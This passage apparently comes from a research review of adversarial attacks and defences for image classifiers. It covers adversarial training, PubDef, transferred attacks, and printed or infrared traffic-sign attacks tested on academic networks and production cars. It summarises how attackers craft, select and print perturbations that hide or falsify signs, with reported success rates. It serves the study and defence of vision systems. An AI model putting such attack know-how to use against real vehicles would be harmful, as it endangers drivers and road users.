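Here f_θ is the network, x is a training image and y is its label. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so each training step approximates it by running PGD on the current network, then adjusts the weights to classify the altered images correctly. Training is slow because each step changes the weights, so the next step has to compute new perturbations. Sitawarin and colleagues credit a 2018 version of this method by Madry and colleagues with the early progress in this field, and say progress has slowed dramatically since.

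A transferred perturbation within ε is one of the changes that the maximum covers. If a network classifies an image correctly under every change of up to ε, no surrogate can produce one that fools it. It follows that

accuracy under a transferred attack ≥ accuracy under the worst possible attack of the same size

Researchers usually estimate the right-hand side by running AutoAttack with the target's own weights. The guide to RobustBench's software gives 59.53% at 8/255 for a CIFAR-10 network from 2019. The highly robust classifier in the 2024 study of human judgements kept about 74%, if that test used all 10,000 images. A transferred attack of the same size should leave such networks at least roughly this accurate.

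Defended classifiers tend to lose little accuracy to attacks transferred from ordinary surrogates, because they rely less on the fragile features that those attacks exploit. Across the 66 defended CIFAR-10 targets that Fenaux and colleagues tested, the most damaging method removed only 4.6 percentage points of accuracy on average when it used ordinary surrogates.

Djilani and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet at 4/255. LGV, which retrains the surrogate first, changed the answer on about 90% of images for an ordinary ResNet-50 but only 2.9% for an adversarially trained one. The other methods that rely on transfer alone succeeded even less often against the latter. Against much larger networks with more elaborate adversarial training, these methods succeeded on about 1% of images or fewer.

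A classifier that ranks high in white-box tests may not rank as high against transferred attacks. One that Djilani and colleagues tested blends the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one, and it came second on RobustBench's ImageNet list. Several transferred attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with plain adversarial training. The researchers suspect this is because the ordinary network resembles the attacker's surrogates.

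The main drawback of adversarial training is that it lowers clean accuracy, by 11 points in the CIFAR-10 test above. Whether it is still worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that a share p of incoming images carry the worst of the 264 attacks. The undefended network's overall accuracy is 96.3 · (1 − p), and the adversarially trained network's is 85.3 − 16.5 · p. The two are equal when p is about 14%, so adversarial training lowers overall accuracy if attacks are rarer than that. For PubDef the break-even point is about 0.2%. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which is wrong for a car that may misread a stop sign.

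### Training on ready-made attacks

PubDef avoids most of the loss of clean accuracy by defending against much less. Adversarial training prepares a network for any perturbation within ε, while PubDef prepares it for perturbations that an attacker can compute on public classifiers. The method works as follows:

1. Choose four public surrogates of different kinds.
2. Run PGD on each surrogate to make several altered versions of every training image.
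3. Train a new network on the original images and, at each step, on altered images from one surrogate drawn at random.

In symbols, the training minimises the average of

L(f_θ(x), y) + π₁ · L(f_θ(x₁), y) + … + π₄ · L(f_θ(x₄), y)

where x₁ to x₄ are the versions of x altered on the four surrogates and the weights π₁ to π₄ add up to 1. The altered images don't depend on the network in training, so the defender computes them only once. By Sitawarin and colleagues' estimate, 50 passes over the training data take about half as much computation as adversarial training.

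The four kinds of surrogate differ in how their developers trained them. One is an ordinary classifier. Two are adversarially trained, one with a limit on each pixel value and the other with a limit on the total length of the perturbation. The last is a classifier trained to cope with image corruptions such as noise and blur. Leaving out one kind weakens the defence, but by very different amounts:

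| Surrogates used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| No ordinary surrogate | 95.4% | 83.4% |
| No surrogate trained with a per-pixel limit | 95.3% | 80.6% |
| No surrogate trained with a length limit | 95.0% | 60.1% |
| No corruption-trained surrogate | 94.9% | 56.9% |

In each case, the worst attack came from a surrogate of the missing kind. The variety of surrogates matters more than their number, since training against all 24 raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

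The choice of surrogates also matters, and a careless one could leave a classifier worse protected than adversarial training, the standard defence. Sitawarin and colleagues chose the most robust public model of each robust kind. When they instead drew one surrogate of each kind at random, accuracy under the worst attack averaged 77.3%. When they didn't ensure that every kind was represented, it averaged 62.9%, which is lower than with adversarial training.

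### Attacks that PubDef did not train on

PubDef's training covered only four of the 264 combinations of surrogate and attack method. Its accuracy was at least 90.3% against those four and against combinations where only the surrogate or only the method was new. It fell to 88.6% when both were new. On ImageNet, the corresponding fall was larger, from 70.6% to 63.0%.

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that transferred perturbations lie in a small part of the space of possible changes, so that a few examples teach a network to resist the rest. To test this, they measured the cosine between perturbations of the same image. It averaged 0.23 among surrogates trained with a per-pixel limit and 0.24 among those trained with a length limit, about ten times the value for random directions. About 15 dimensions captured 90% of the variation within each group.

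The second result is weaker than it looks because each group's 44 perturbations of an image (four surrogates times 11 methods) can span at most 44 dimensions, and the analysis covered only three images. The explanation also fits ordinary surrogates poorly, since PubDef resisted attacks from all 12 of them after training on one, even though their perturbations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04.

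Attacking several surrogates together didn't help the attacker. Sitawarin and colleagues built three groups of four surrogates, one of each kind, and ran all 11 methods on each group. PubDef kept 91.7% accuracy against the best of these 33 attacks, more than it kept against the best attack from a single surrogate. This was a small test of ensembles, since attacks in other studies improved with 16 or more surrogates.

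### Where PubDef fails

An attacker who has PubDef's weights can reduce its accuracy to 0% with PGD, whereas adversarial training gives some protection in that case. PubDef is therefore suitable only for a classifier whose weights stay secret, which rules out many products that run on a customer's own device. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that attackers can extract the weights from a deployed model.

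An attacker who trains a private surrogate may also get past the defence. In the web summary *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023), Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that this attacker is stronger than the one they defend against, but they expect downloaded surrogates to be more common because they take less effort to obtain. Training a surrogate for CIFAR-10 is easy, however, and a ResNet18 whose training was stopped early was a far better surrogate than the finished network. None of the 264 attacks uses such a surrogate or one trained on the target's own labels. PubDef's 88.6% was therefore measured only against those attacks, and it does not set a lower limit on accuracy as white-box tests do for adversarial training.

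PubDef is also vulnerable to attacks that query the model. An attack that searched for a perturbation with 1,000 queries per image cut PubDef's accuracy to 8.8%, while the adversarially trained network kept 67.3%. Adding random noise to every incoming image disrupts the search and raised PubDef's accuracy under attack to 79.8%, slightly above the 78.9% of the adversarially trained network with the same noise. But the noise also lowered PubDef's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%, which removed most of its advantage on clean images.

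### Nine defences without adversarial training

Many proposed defences are designed to stop attacks without training on adversarial examples. Mahmood and colleagues tested nine of them, all from 2018 or later, on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) | Applies a random series of changes to the image, such as swirling, zooming and noise |
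| Distribution classifier | Classifies many randomly altered copies, then uses a second classifier on the spread of answers |
| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds the image with two small networks |
| Feature Distillation | Uses a modified form of JPEG compression to remove the perturbation |
| Buffer Zones (BUZz) | Gives the image to several networks, each with its own secret transformation, and rejects it unless all agree |
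| Ensemble diversity | Averages several networks trained to differ in their less likely answers |
| Error-correcting codes | Represents each class by a code word, chosen so that the words differ in many places |
| The Odds are Odd | Adds noise to copies of the image and uses a statistical test on the outputs to detect attacks |
| k-Winner-Take-All | Replaces a standard function inside the network with one that jumps abruptly |

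Some of these defences stop white-box attacks by hiding the gradient, which is called gradient masking. For example, the jumps in k-Winner-Take-All make the target's gradient a poor guide to its loss. A transferred attack doesn't use the target's gradient, so masking may not stop it, even though a defence against white-box attacks is usually assumed to work against weaker attackers too.

Mahmood and colleagues measured the gain from each defence as

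gain = accuracy under attack with the defence − accuracy under the same attack without it

The tests used six attack methods, with surrogates trained both with and without label queries to the defended target. Seven of the nine defences raised accuracy under attack by less than 25 percentage points. Without a defence, the CIFAR-10 target classified 25.9% of images correctly under the momentum attack when the attacker had all the training data and could query the target. A gain of 25 points would raise that to about 51%, so the target would still misread nearly half of the images.

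A defence's gain in accuracy under attack doesn't include its effect on unaltered images. BaRT and BUZz, which transform images heavily, greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The gain also depends on the strength of the attack. When the attacker could query the target and used the Carlini–Wagner method, the undefended target kept about 99% accuracy, so no defence could gain more than about one percentage point.

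Mahmood and colleagues left out adversarial training to measure what each defense idea achieves on its own. Their result is therefore little evidence against adversarial training, which kept 68.8% accuracy in the later test by Sitawarin and colleagues. Adversarial training also helped DVERGE and TRS, which each classified about 30% of images correctly without it and 60% or more with it. Even with it, neither did better than a single adversarially trained network.

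### Whether a defended target falls to a defended surrogate

Fenaux and colleagues and Awad and colleagues both found that attacks built on defended surrogates remove more accuracy from defended targets than attacks built on ordinary ones. Across 66 defended CIFAR-10 targets, Fenaux and colleagues measured an average drop of up to 17.2 points with defended surrogates, compared with at most 4.6 points with ordinary ones. The adversarially trained network in Sitawarin and colleagues' test lost a similar 16.5 points. The last two results suggest that a strong transferred attack at this size removes about 17 points from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier.

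On ImageNet at 4/255, the largest average drop in accuracy in Fenaux and colleagues' tests was 8.2 points. Djilani and colleagues found that robust surrogates produced gains of a similar order on ImageNet. Replacing an ordinary surrogate with a robust one raised an attack's success rate against the very robust Swin-L transformer from 0.5% to 8.2% of images. Tests that use only ordinary surrogates make defended targets look safer than they are, but attacks that use robust surrogates still leave most of the accuracy intact.

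### Whether to keep the defence secret

If the best surrogate depends on whether the target has a defence, a defender might gain by keeping the defence secret. Fenaux and colleagues modelled this as a game in which the defender chooses an ordinary or a defended target and the attacker chooses an ordinary or a defended surrogate. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that the target misclassifies when the attacker runs AutoAttack on the surrogate.

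| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 96.57% | 13.87% |
| Defended surrogate | 16.55% | 25.05% |

A defender who announces the defence faces a defended surrogate and misreads 25.05% of the images. A secretive defender can do slightly better by choosing at random, with a 12.26% chance of using the ordinary target. The attacker then gets the same result from either surrogate:

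0.1226 · 96.57% + 0.8774 · 13.87% ≈ 24.01%

0.1226 · 16.55% + 0.8774 · 25.05% ≈ 24.01%

Secrecy therefore makes a difference of 1.04 points, the largest for any of the nine attack methods on either dataset. If the attacker can also choose the method, the difference disappears on CIFAR-10 and is 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, but on these figures the conflict is very small.

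Secrecy could help the defender more against a less informed attacker. The game assumes that the attacker knows how often the defender uses each kind of target. An attacker who wrongly assumes that the target is undefended will choose an ordinary surrogate, and in the table a defended target then misclassifies 13.87% of the images instead of 25.05%. The defender loses this 11-point benefit once the attacker corrects the mistake. An attacker who can submit two images can also try one from each kind of surrogate.

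Fenaux and colleagues suggest that choosing at random among several defences might help more, but an experiment by Sitawarin and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. They trained four networks, each on PGD examples from a different surrogate, and calculated that a defender who chose among them at random, in the best proportions, would average 73.0% accuracy. A single network trained on examples from all four surrogates kept at least 90.4% accuracy against attacks from each one.

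### Whether common tests overstate transfer

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) argues that researchers often mistake ordinary image damage for transfer. It mainly objects to untargeted attacks at 16/255, a common test on ImageNet, because they could succeed just by obscuring the picture.

The evidence comes from 500 ImageNet photographs that every classifier got right before the attack. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the strongest of seven methods fooled three ordinary classifiers of other designs on an average of 71.9% of the photographs at a perturbation limit of 16/255, and 14.3% at 4/255. A targeted version succeeded on 11.7% at 16/255.

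These numbers show that the choice of test matters a great deal, but they don't show that image damage caused the high rate. A smaller perturbation also moves the image less far in a direction that the networks share, so the rate would fall whether or not damage was the cause. The PGD results are even evidence against damage. At the same 16/255, PGD from the same surrogate fooled the targets on only 6.2% of the photographs, so the size of the change alone can't account for the other method's 71.9%, although that method's pattern may obscure the picture more. Flipped perturbations or matched noise would have tested the effect of damage more directly.

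The study is more convincing about what robust classifiers have in common. It maps the sign of the gradient at each pixel value (+1, −1, or 0 if the gradient is very small) and compares these maps between networks. The maps of robust networks are consistently similar, even across designs, while those of ordinary networks are almost unrelated. PGD at 4/255 transferred between four robust ImageNet classifiers on 5.8% of the photographs on average, about as often as the specially designed method that had done best against ordinary targets.

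PGD fooled these classifiers on 14% to 42% of the photographs when it used the target's own weights. Transferred PGD fooled them an eighth to a quarter as often, depending on the target. Robust classifiers do share weaknesses, but a transferred attack exploits only a small part of them, so the subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, is too strong for these classifiers.

The claim fits purifiers better. A purifier is a program that cleans an image before a classifier sees it, for example by blurring it, compressing it, or adding noise and removing it again with an image generator. The study computed attacks through one purifier and tested them on eight others, again on ImageNet photographs at 4/255. The attacks succeeded on 58% to 96% of the photographs, with an average of about 79%. (The study's own average of 80.4% includes a target without a purifier.)

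However, this attacker had a large advantage. Every purifier passed its output to the same ordinary ResNet-50, and the attacker knew that classifier's weights, so only the purifier was secret. Even with this advantage, attacks computed through a simple blur succeeded against the strongest purifiers on fewer than one photograph in ten. The experiment doesn't show how well such attacks work when the classifier is also secret.

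### Defended traffic-sign classifiers

None of these studies of defences used traffic signs. The closest evidence comes from the two adversarially trained CLIP models in the X-Transfer experiments, which lost more of their clean accuracy on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10. Those general-purpose models were trained on much smaller image changes than the pattern used to attack them, so their results are a poor guide to how a small sign classifier would perform if its training matched the size of the attack.

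Adversarial training may reduce clean accuracy less on signs than on CIFAR-10, because signs have simple shapes and strong colours that a small perturbation can't remove. The loss would probably be largest for the rarest classes and the smallest, darkest pictures. A useful test would be to train an ordinary, an adversarially trained and a PubDef classifier on GTSRB and attack all three at 8/255. The surrogates should include defended networks and some trained on separate physical signs, and each target's score should be its accuracy under the attack that lowers it most.

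## Other traffic-sign classifiers, printed signs and cars

Printed signs have occasionally fooled traffic-sign recognition in production cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car, and 28 had no effect. Most results on GTSRB come from a few networks that classify cropped images the attacker has altered digitally. A car uses a different network and must first find the sign in video.

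### Whether the usual networks are typical

Studies of attacks on traffic-sign classifiers often use the same two convolutional networks, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, named after the datasets they usually classify. LISA contains American signs. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) trained both networks on both datasets. They added a third common network, CNN-STN, which learns to straighten and centre the sign before classifying it, and five general-purpose networks such as ResNet18. On GTSRB, the three common networks reached 98.1% to 99.4% clean accuracy, and the general-purpose ones reached 96.1% to 99.2%.

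The attacks used each network's own weights, so they measure the network's sensitivity, not how well attacks transfer to it. One version looked like dirt or graffiti, and the other allowed conspicuous changes. Neither version set a limit ε on the size of the changes. LISA-CNN was the easiest to fool, while MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted both versions. Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that the usual traffic-sign networks are more vulnerable than general-purpose ones, and that researchers should test new attacks on a wider range of networks.

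The advice is sound, but the ranking is based on only two signs per dataset. The networks trained on GTSRB also tended to misread the unaltered versions of these signs, so it is hard to tell how much the attack added to the errors.

For the three usual networks, the researchers also printed the altered stop signs and moved a camera towards them. The table gives the share of frames that each network classified as the speed limit the attacker chose.

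| Network | LISA, subtle | LISA, conspicuous | GTSRB, subtle | GTSRB, conspicuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.0% | 61.0% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The training data mattered as much as the network design. The subtle attack succeeded against LISA-CNN in every frame when the network was trained on American signs (LISA), but in almost none when it was trained on German signs (GTSRB). Pavlitska and colleagues suspect that LISA's small size makes networks trained on it easier to attack. The target speed limit also differed, because GTSRB has no sign for 45. A network that scores 0% in the table may still have misclassified the stop sign, because the table counts only the attacker's chosen answer.

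### Attacks on accurate GTSRB classifiers

Kingery and Bunting's traffic-sign target had a clean accuracy of only 85%, so a more accurate classifier might have resisted better. Woitschek and Schneider (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, attacked one whose clean accuracy was over 99.9%. They trained surrogates by querying the target for labels, using a variant of Papernot and colleagues' algorithm and starting from ten GTSRB images per class. For one surrogate, they started from unrelated photographs instead and used no traffic-sign images.

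Woitschek and Schneider tried to make the target read a stop sign as a speed limit of 60. They tested each altered version, without printing it, under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, perspective, colour, size and background noise. The target classified 94.2% of unaltered signs correctly under such changes.

| Attack computed on | Surrogate's accuracy on GTSRB | Read as 60, no limit on the change | Still read as stop | Read as 60, less visible change | Still read as stop |
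|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | – | 98.2% | 0.4% | 76.4% | 18.1% |
| Surrogate of the same design | 98.6% | 95.8% | 3.8% | 70.6% | 26.1% |
| VGG11 | 99.7% | 90.8% | 5.6% | – | – |
| VGG11, unrelated photographs | 95.2% | 94.8% | 4.2% | 56.3% | 38.9% |
| SqueezeNet | 94.4% | 77.3% | 7.5% | – | – |
| Black rectangles placed by hand | – | – | – | 46.9% | 18.9% |

This target was vulnerable despite its high clean accuracy. However, the changes were large. A person could easily see the unlimited ones, and the less visible ones worked less well. The table covers one stop sign seen in many ways, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often the attack would work on other signs, although Woitschek and Schneider report similar behaviour in other cases they tried.

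For the last row, the researchers placed plain black rectangles over the parts of the sign where the computed changes were concentrated. The target then classified the sign correctly only 18.9% of the time, less often than under either of the less visible transferred attacks. The computed patterns were better at producing the chosen answer of 60, but covering the right parts of the sign reduced accuracy at least as much.

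Far fewer adversarial signs transfer when the attack makes only small changes and the attacker can't query the target. *DARTS* used two convolutional networks with 98.5% and 98.7% clean accuracy on GTSRB, one as the surrogate and one as the target. It altered 22 high-resolution sign pictures, each towards 20 different wrong classes. The surrogate assigned the chosen wrong class to 54.34% of the altered pictures, and the target did so for 7.14%. These rates count only the chosen class, so the target may have misclassified more than 7.14%.

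*DARTS* also tested a traffic-sign classifier defended by adversarial training with FGSM at an ε of 0.3. The training cut the success rate of white-box attacks from 54.34% to 2.53%. The defended network still scored 96.37% on validation images, so the training probably lowered clean accuracy by about two points, much less than the 11 points in the CIFAR-10 comparison. But the paper doesn't report attacks transferred to the defended network, and training on single FGSM steps can mask a network's gradients without making it robust.

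### What happens to a perturbation outside the computer

A digital perturbation reaches the classifier exactly as the attacker computed it, but a printed one must still work after the printer, the light, the camera and the software that crops and rescales the sign have altered it.

A change of 8/255 is only about 3% of the range from black to white, so a printer's ordinary colour errors can be larger than the change itself. Halving the light on a sign also halves the difference in reflected light between altered and unaltered patches, but the camera's noise doesn't fall by as much.

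A perturbation printed on a sign blurs with distance. The smallest GTSRB pictures are 15×15 pixels. If an attacker computes a perturbation as a 32×32 grid of squares and the camera captures the sign at 15×15 pixels, each camera pixel averages about 4.6 squares, so lightened and darkened squares partly cancel.

A slightly different viewing angle weakens the perturbation in a similar way, because the printed squares no longer line up with the camera's pixels. Suppose the picture shifts by half a pixel both sideways and downwards, so that each new pixel is the average of four old ones. If the attacker changed each old pixel by +ε or −ε independently of its neighbours, the typical change falls to ε/2. If the pluses and minuses alternate like the squares of a chessboard, the change falls to zero.

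Attackers look for changes that work on average over many simulated views. This favours large areas of even colour, which survive blurring and small shifts. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that physical attacks typically need much larger changes than digital ones. Many physical attacks use patches.

A patch's success rate can't be compared with that of an attack at a given ε, because a patch may change its pixels by any amount but covers only part of the sign. For example, a patch that covers a tenth of a 32×32 colour picture and changes every value there by half the range has an ε of 0.5, about 16 times the usual 8/255, although nine tenths of the picture stays the same. The Euclidean length of the change is 0.5 · √307, or about 8.8, compared with 1.7 for FGSM at 8/255. Neither number measures how noticeable the patch would be to a driver.

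An attack that works in simulated views can still fail when the sign is printed. In Pavlitska and colleagues' test, CNN-STN trained on LISA classified one altered stop sign as a speed limit of 45 with 99.99% confidence on the computer, but never gave it that label in the printed test.

### Printed signs in front of a camera

In *DARTS*, the printed signs were far more effective attacks than the digital ones. The researchers chose two altered traffic signs that had worked consistently in simulation, printed them at 30 inches square and put them up beside a road. They filmed each from a car approaching at about 16 km/h from 25 metres away, then ran the videos through both networks. For the more effective sign, the target network gave the attacker's chosen label in 96.68% of the frames in which the software detected a sign.

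The higher figure is consistent with the 7.14% from the digital test because the two measure different things. The 7.14% estimates how often an altered sign transfers at all, so it is more relevant to estimating how much accuracy a target loses. The higher figure shows how steadily a single well-chosen sign keeps working as the car approaches, which matters more for an attacker who needs only one sign that works.

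Ji and colleagues tested transfer with narrow patches along the edges of signs, which leave the number or symbol uncovered. The patches covered less than 10% of the picture on average. They trained GTSRB-CNN, MobileNetV3, ResNet18 and ResNet50 on TSRD, another sign collection, and clean accuracy was between 96.8% and 99.4%.

In the digital test, up to 74.0% of the altered images that fooled the surrogate also fooled a second network. The attack's best success rates on the surrogates were 80% to 92%, so the rate over all images would be roughly 59% to 68% if the images that failed on the surrogate also failed on the target. Patches computed on GTSRB-CNN worked well against ResNet18, ResNet50 and MobileNetV3, but patches computed on those three had little effect on GTSRB-CNN.

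This complicates Pavlitska and colleagues' warning about the usual networks. GTSRB-CNN may be easier than a modern network to attack with its own weights but harder to attack from a modern surrogate, because a sensitive target's gradient may still align poorly with the surrogate's. Ji and colleagues suggest differences in architecture as the cause. A test that uses GTSRB-CNN as its only target could therefore understate how much an attack from a modern surrogate affects other networks. A test that uses it as the only surrogate does not reveal the problem.

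Using several surrogates should improve transfer between traffic-sign classifiers, as it does on CIFAR-10. *Public-attention-based Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Chi, Msahli and colleagues, 2023) combined two or three traffic-sign networks as surrogates, and the attack's success rate against a hidden network rose with the number of surrogates.

Ji and colleagues then printed the GTSRB-CNN images that had transferred best and photographed them with a phone. All four networks classified the unaltered prints correctly.

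| Network | Share of altered prints misread |
|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN, the surrogate | 78.3% |
| ResNet50 | 51.7% |
| ResNet18 | 46.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 43.3% |

About half the attack's effect on other networks remained after the signs were printed and photographed, but the conditions favoured the attack. The signs were printed on A4 paper and photographed with a phone from at most 1.5 metres away, at angles of up to 15 degrees. Even within 1.5 metres, success against GTSRB-CNN fell with distance. Ji and colleagues point out that the prints were much smaller than real signs, which probably made distance matter more.

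An attacker can also change a sign's appearance with light. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) projected infrared patterns that people can't see but many car cameras record. They report success rates of up to 100% in some real-world conditions, including from a car moving at up to 30 km/h. But their attacker can query the target and see its probabilities, much more access than a transferred attack assumes. The attack also fails if the camera filters out infrared light. The team's detector for these patterns reached an F1 score of up to 99%, a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms.

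### Finding a sign in video

Each GTSRB picture is cropped to a single sign, which the classifier has to identify. A car's camera records whole scenes, so the software must also find any signs in them. Zimmer and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A two-stage system first finds anything that looks like a sign, then passes the crop to a classifier. A single-stage system finds and identifies signs in one step, which is efficient but works less well as the number of classes grows.

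Finding a sign in a road scene is hard even without an attacker. The main *DARTS* classifier correctly identified 98.5% of cropped GTSRB signs. Combined with a simple detector for round signs, it scored 77.1% mean average precision on full road scenes. This measure penalizes missed signs and false detections as well as misclassifications, so it isn't an accuracy, but it gives an idea of how much a test on cropped signs leaves out.

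A detector can fail by missing a sign, giving it the wrong name or reporting one that isn't there. Gao counted these failures separately in *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, an undated master's thesis from Delft. The attack used repeated queries to a detector that sorts signs into three broad groups: prohibitory, mandatory and danger. Of 2,626 results on altered images, 59.9% were correct, 37.7% were missed signs, 1.5% had the wrong name and 1.0% were false detections. Missed signs made up 94% of the failures. A wrong name is less likely with three groups than with 43 classes, but accuracy on cropped signs doesn't measure missed signs at all.

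These altered images transferred poorly to three other detectors. They did more damage there than random changes of similar size, but by a much smaller margin than on the original detector.

As a control, Gao also placed two small patches at random positions on each sign, without designing them to mislead the detector. These patches caused failures in 20.1% of results. Most studies of physical attacks need such a control, because a 20% success rate might come entirely from covering part of the sign.

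Attackers can also cause false detections with objects that aren't traffic signs, which is another risk that a dataset of real signs can't measure. In the *DARTS* road test, the best altered version of a blank round sign made the target network report the chosen traffic sign in 97.7% of the frames with a detection. For the best altered company logo, the figure was 32.7%.

### Selected signs and a production car

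In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tested transferred attacks on a production car's sign recognition. They knew nothing about its software and saw only its final outputs. Their surrogates were small networks trained on the GTSRB speed-limit signs, with clean accuracies of 98% and 98.5%.

They expected fewer than 5% of their signs to work, so they made about 1,500 candidates and filtered them before printing any. They showed each candidate on a television screen, photographed it from many positions, and classified the photographs with a DenseNet that had not been used to compute the changes. About 100 candidates fooled the DenseNet in more than 90% of the positions from which it classified the original sign correctly. They chose the final set from these by hand, partly by how visible the changes were.

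About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car on a test track, at 30 to 70 km/h and in varying daylight. Those signs fooled it on almost every lap.

The 40% success rate applies to signs that had passed a demanding selection. If 40% of the roughly 100 shortlisted candidates would have worked, that is 40 out of 1,500, or 2.7%. The rate without selection could be higher, because some rejected candidates would probably have fooled the car too, but the team tested none of them on the car. The experiment is better evidence that an attacker can find a working sign than that an average sign works.

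The figure also depends on how Morgulis and colleagues counted success. They counted a sign as successful if the car showed the attacker's chosen speed limit, or if the recognition system froze for about a minute, which it unexpectedly did for some signs. They counted a failure when the car showed nothing, because they considered ignoring a suspicious sign a reasonable defence. But a missing speed limit may be nearly as bad as a wrong one for a driver who relies on the display.

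### Tests on four commercial car models

Wang and colleagues reproduced three published patch attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and tested them on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from major brands, using stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They counted an attack as successful when the car failed to show the sign. They computed each attack on two surrogate detectors. Not every car recognises both kinds of sign, which left five pairings of car and sign, and 30 combinations of pairing, attack and surrogate. They ran each combination three times.

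The table compares the results on cars with the transfer rates reported in the original papers. The last two columns come from a separate test on six academic detectors, described below.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on a car | Average over frames, academic detectors | Estimate for the whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 42.6% | 14.5% |
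| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 35.7% | 11.0% |
| All | 51.6% | 2 of 30 | 39.1% | 12.6% |

Two of the 30 combinations worked (6.7%), compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Each combination gave the same result in all three runs. Both successes hid a stop sign from the same car, and the attack with the best published transfer rate fooled none of the cars. Results on academic networks were therefore a poor guide to both the success rate and which attack would work. The 6.7% rate is uncertain because the combinations were few and related. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1% to 22%.

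Wang and colleagues think memory is part of the explanation. In one experiment they showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still displayed the sign. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment of the approach, because the car stores the sign after one correct reading.

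Suppose the approach gives the car m separate chances to read the sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability p. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is

pᵐ

With p at 50% and five chances, this is about 3%. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there has the reverse advantage, since one false reading is enough:

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

This gives about 97% for the same numbers. Most earlier studies averaged success over frames or distances, which would give 50% in both cases. Wang and colleagues calculated the estimates in the last column of the table with a more general version of these formulas, which uses a separate success rate for each stretch of road. For SIB, which has versions for both purposes, they estimate that transferred attacks would hide a sign 12.4% of the time and create a false one 64.2% of the time.

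The formulas treat the chances as independent, which they probably aren't. If a patch fools a detector at 20 metres, it is more likely to fool it at 15 metres too, so the true rate for hiding a sign could be well above pᵐ. The results on the cars also suggest that the chances aren't independent, because each combination either always worked or never did.

Memory also can't explain all the results on the cars. All six attacks failed on the one car model without memory, and both successful attacks were on a model that has it. The more likely reason the attacks failed on the model without memory is that patches computed on public detectors didn't transfer to its software.

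The test conditions probably favoured the cars. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with just under four seconds at 30 mph. If a car gets one independent chance per second to detect the sign, and the attack has a 90% probability of preventing detection each time, the attack hides the sign for the whole distance on about 10% of approaches at 5 mph and 66% at 30 mph. The bright afternoon light may also have made the signs easier to read.

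None of these tests covered the error that GTSRB accuracy measures, in which the software finds a sign but gives it the wrong name. The effect of memory on such an attack depends on how the car handles conflicting readings. If it keeps the first reading, the attack has to work at long range, where the sign is small and the pattern blurred. If later readings replace earlier ones, only the last few metres matter for a speed limit. Morgulis and colleagues' signs did make a car display wrong speed limits, but that was a single car in 2019, and Wang and colleagues leave the question for newer models to future work.
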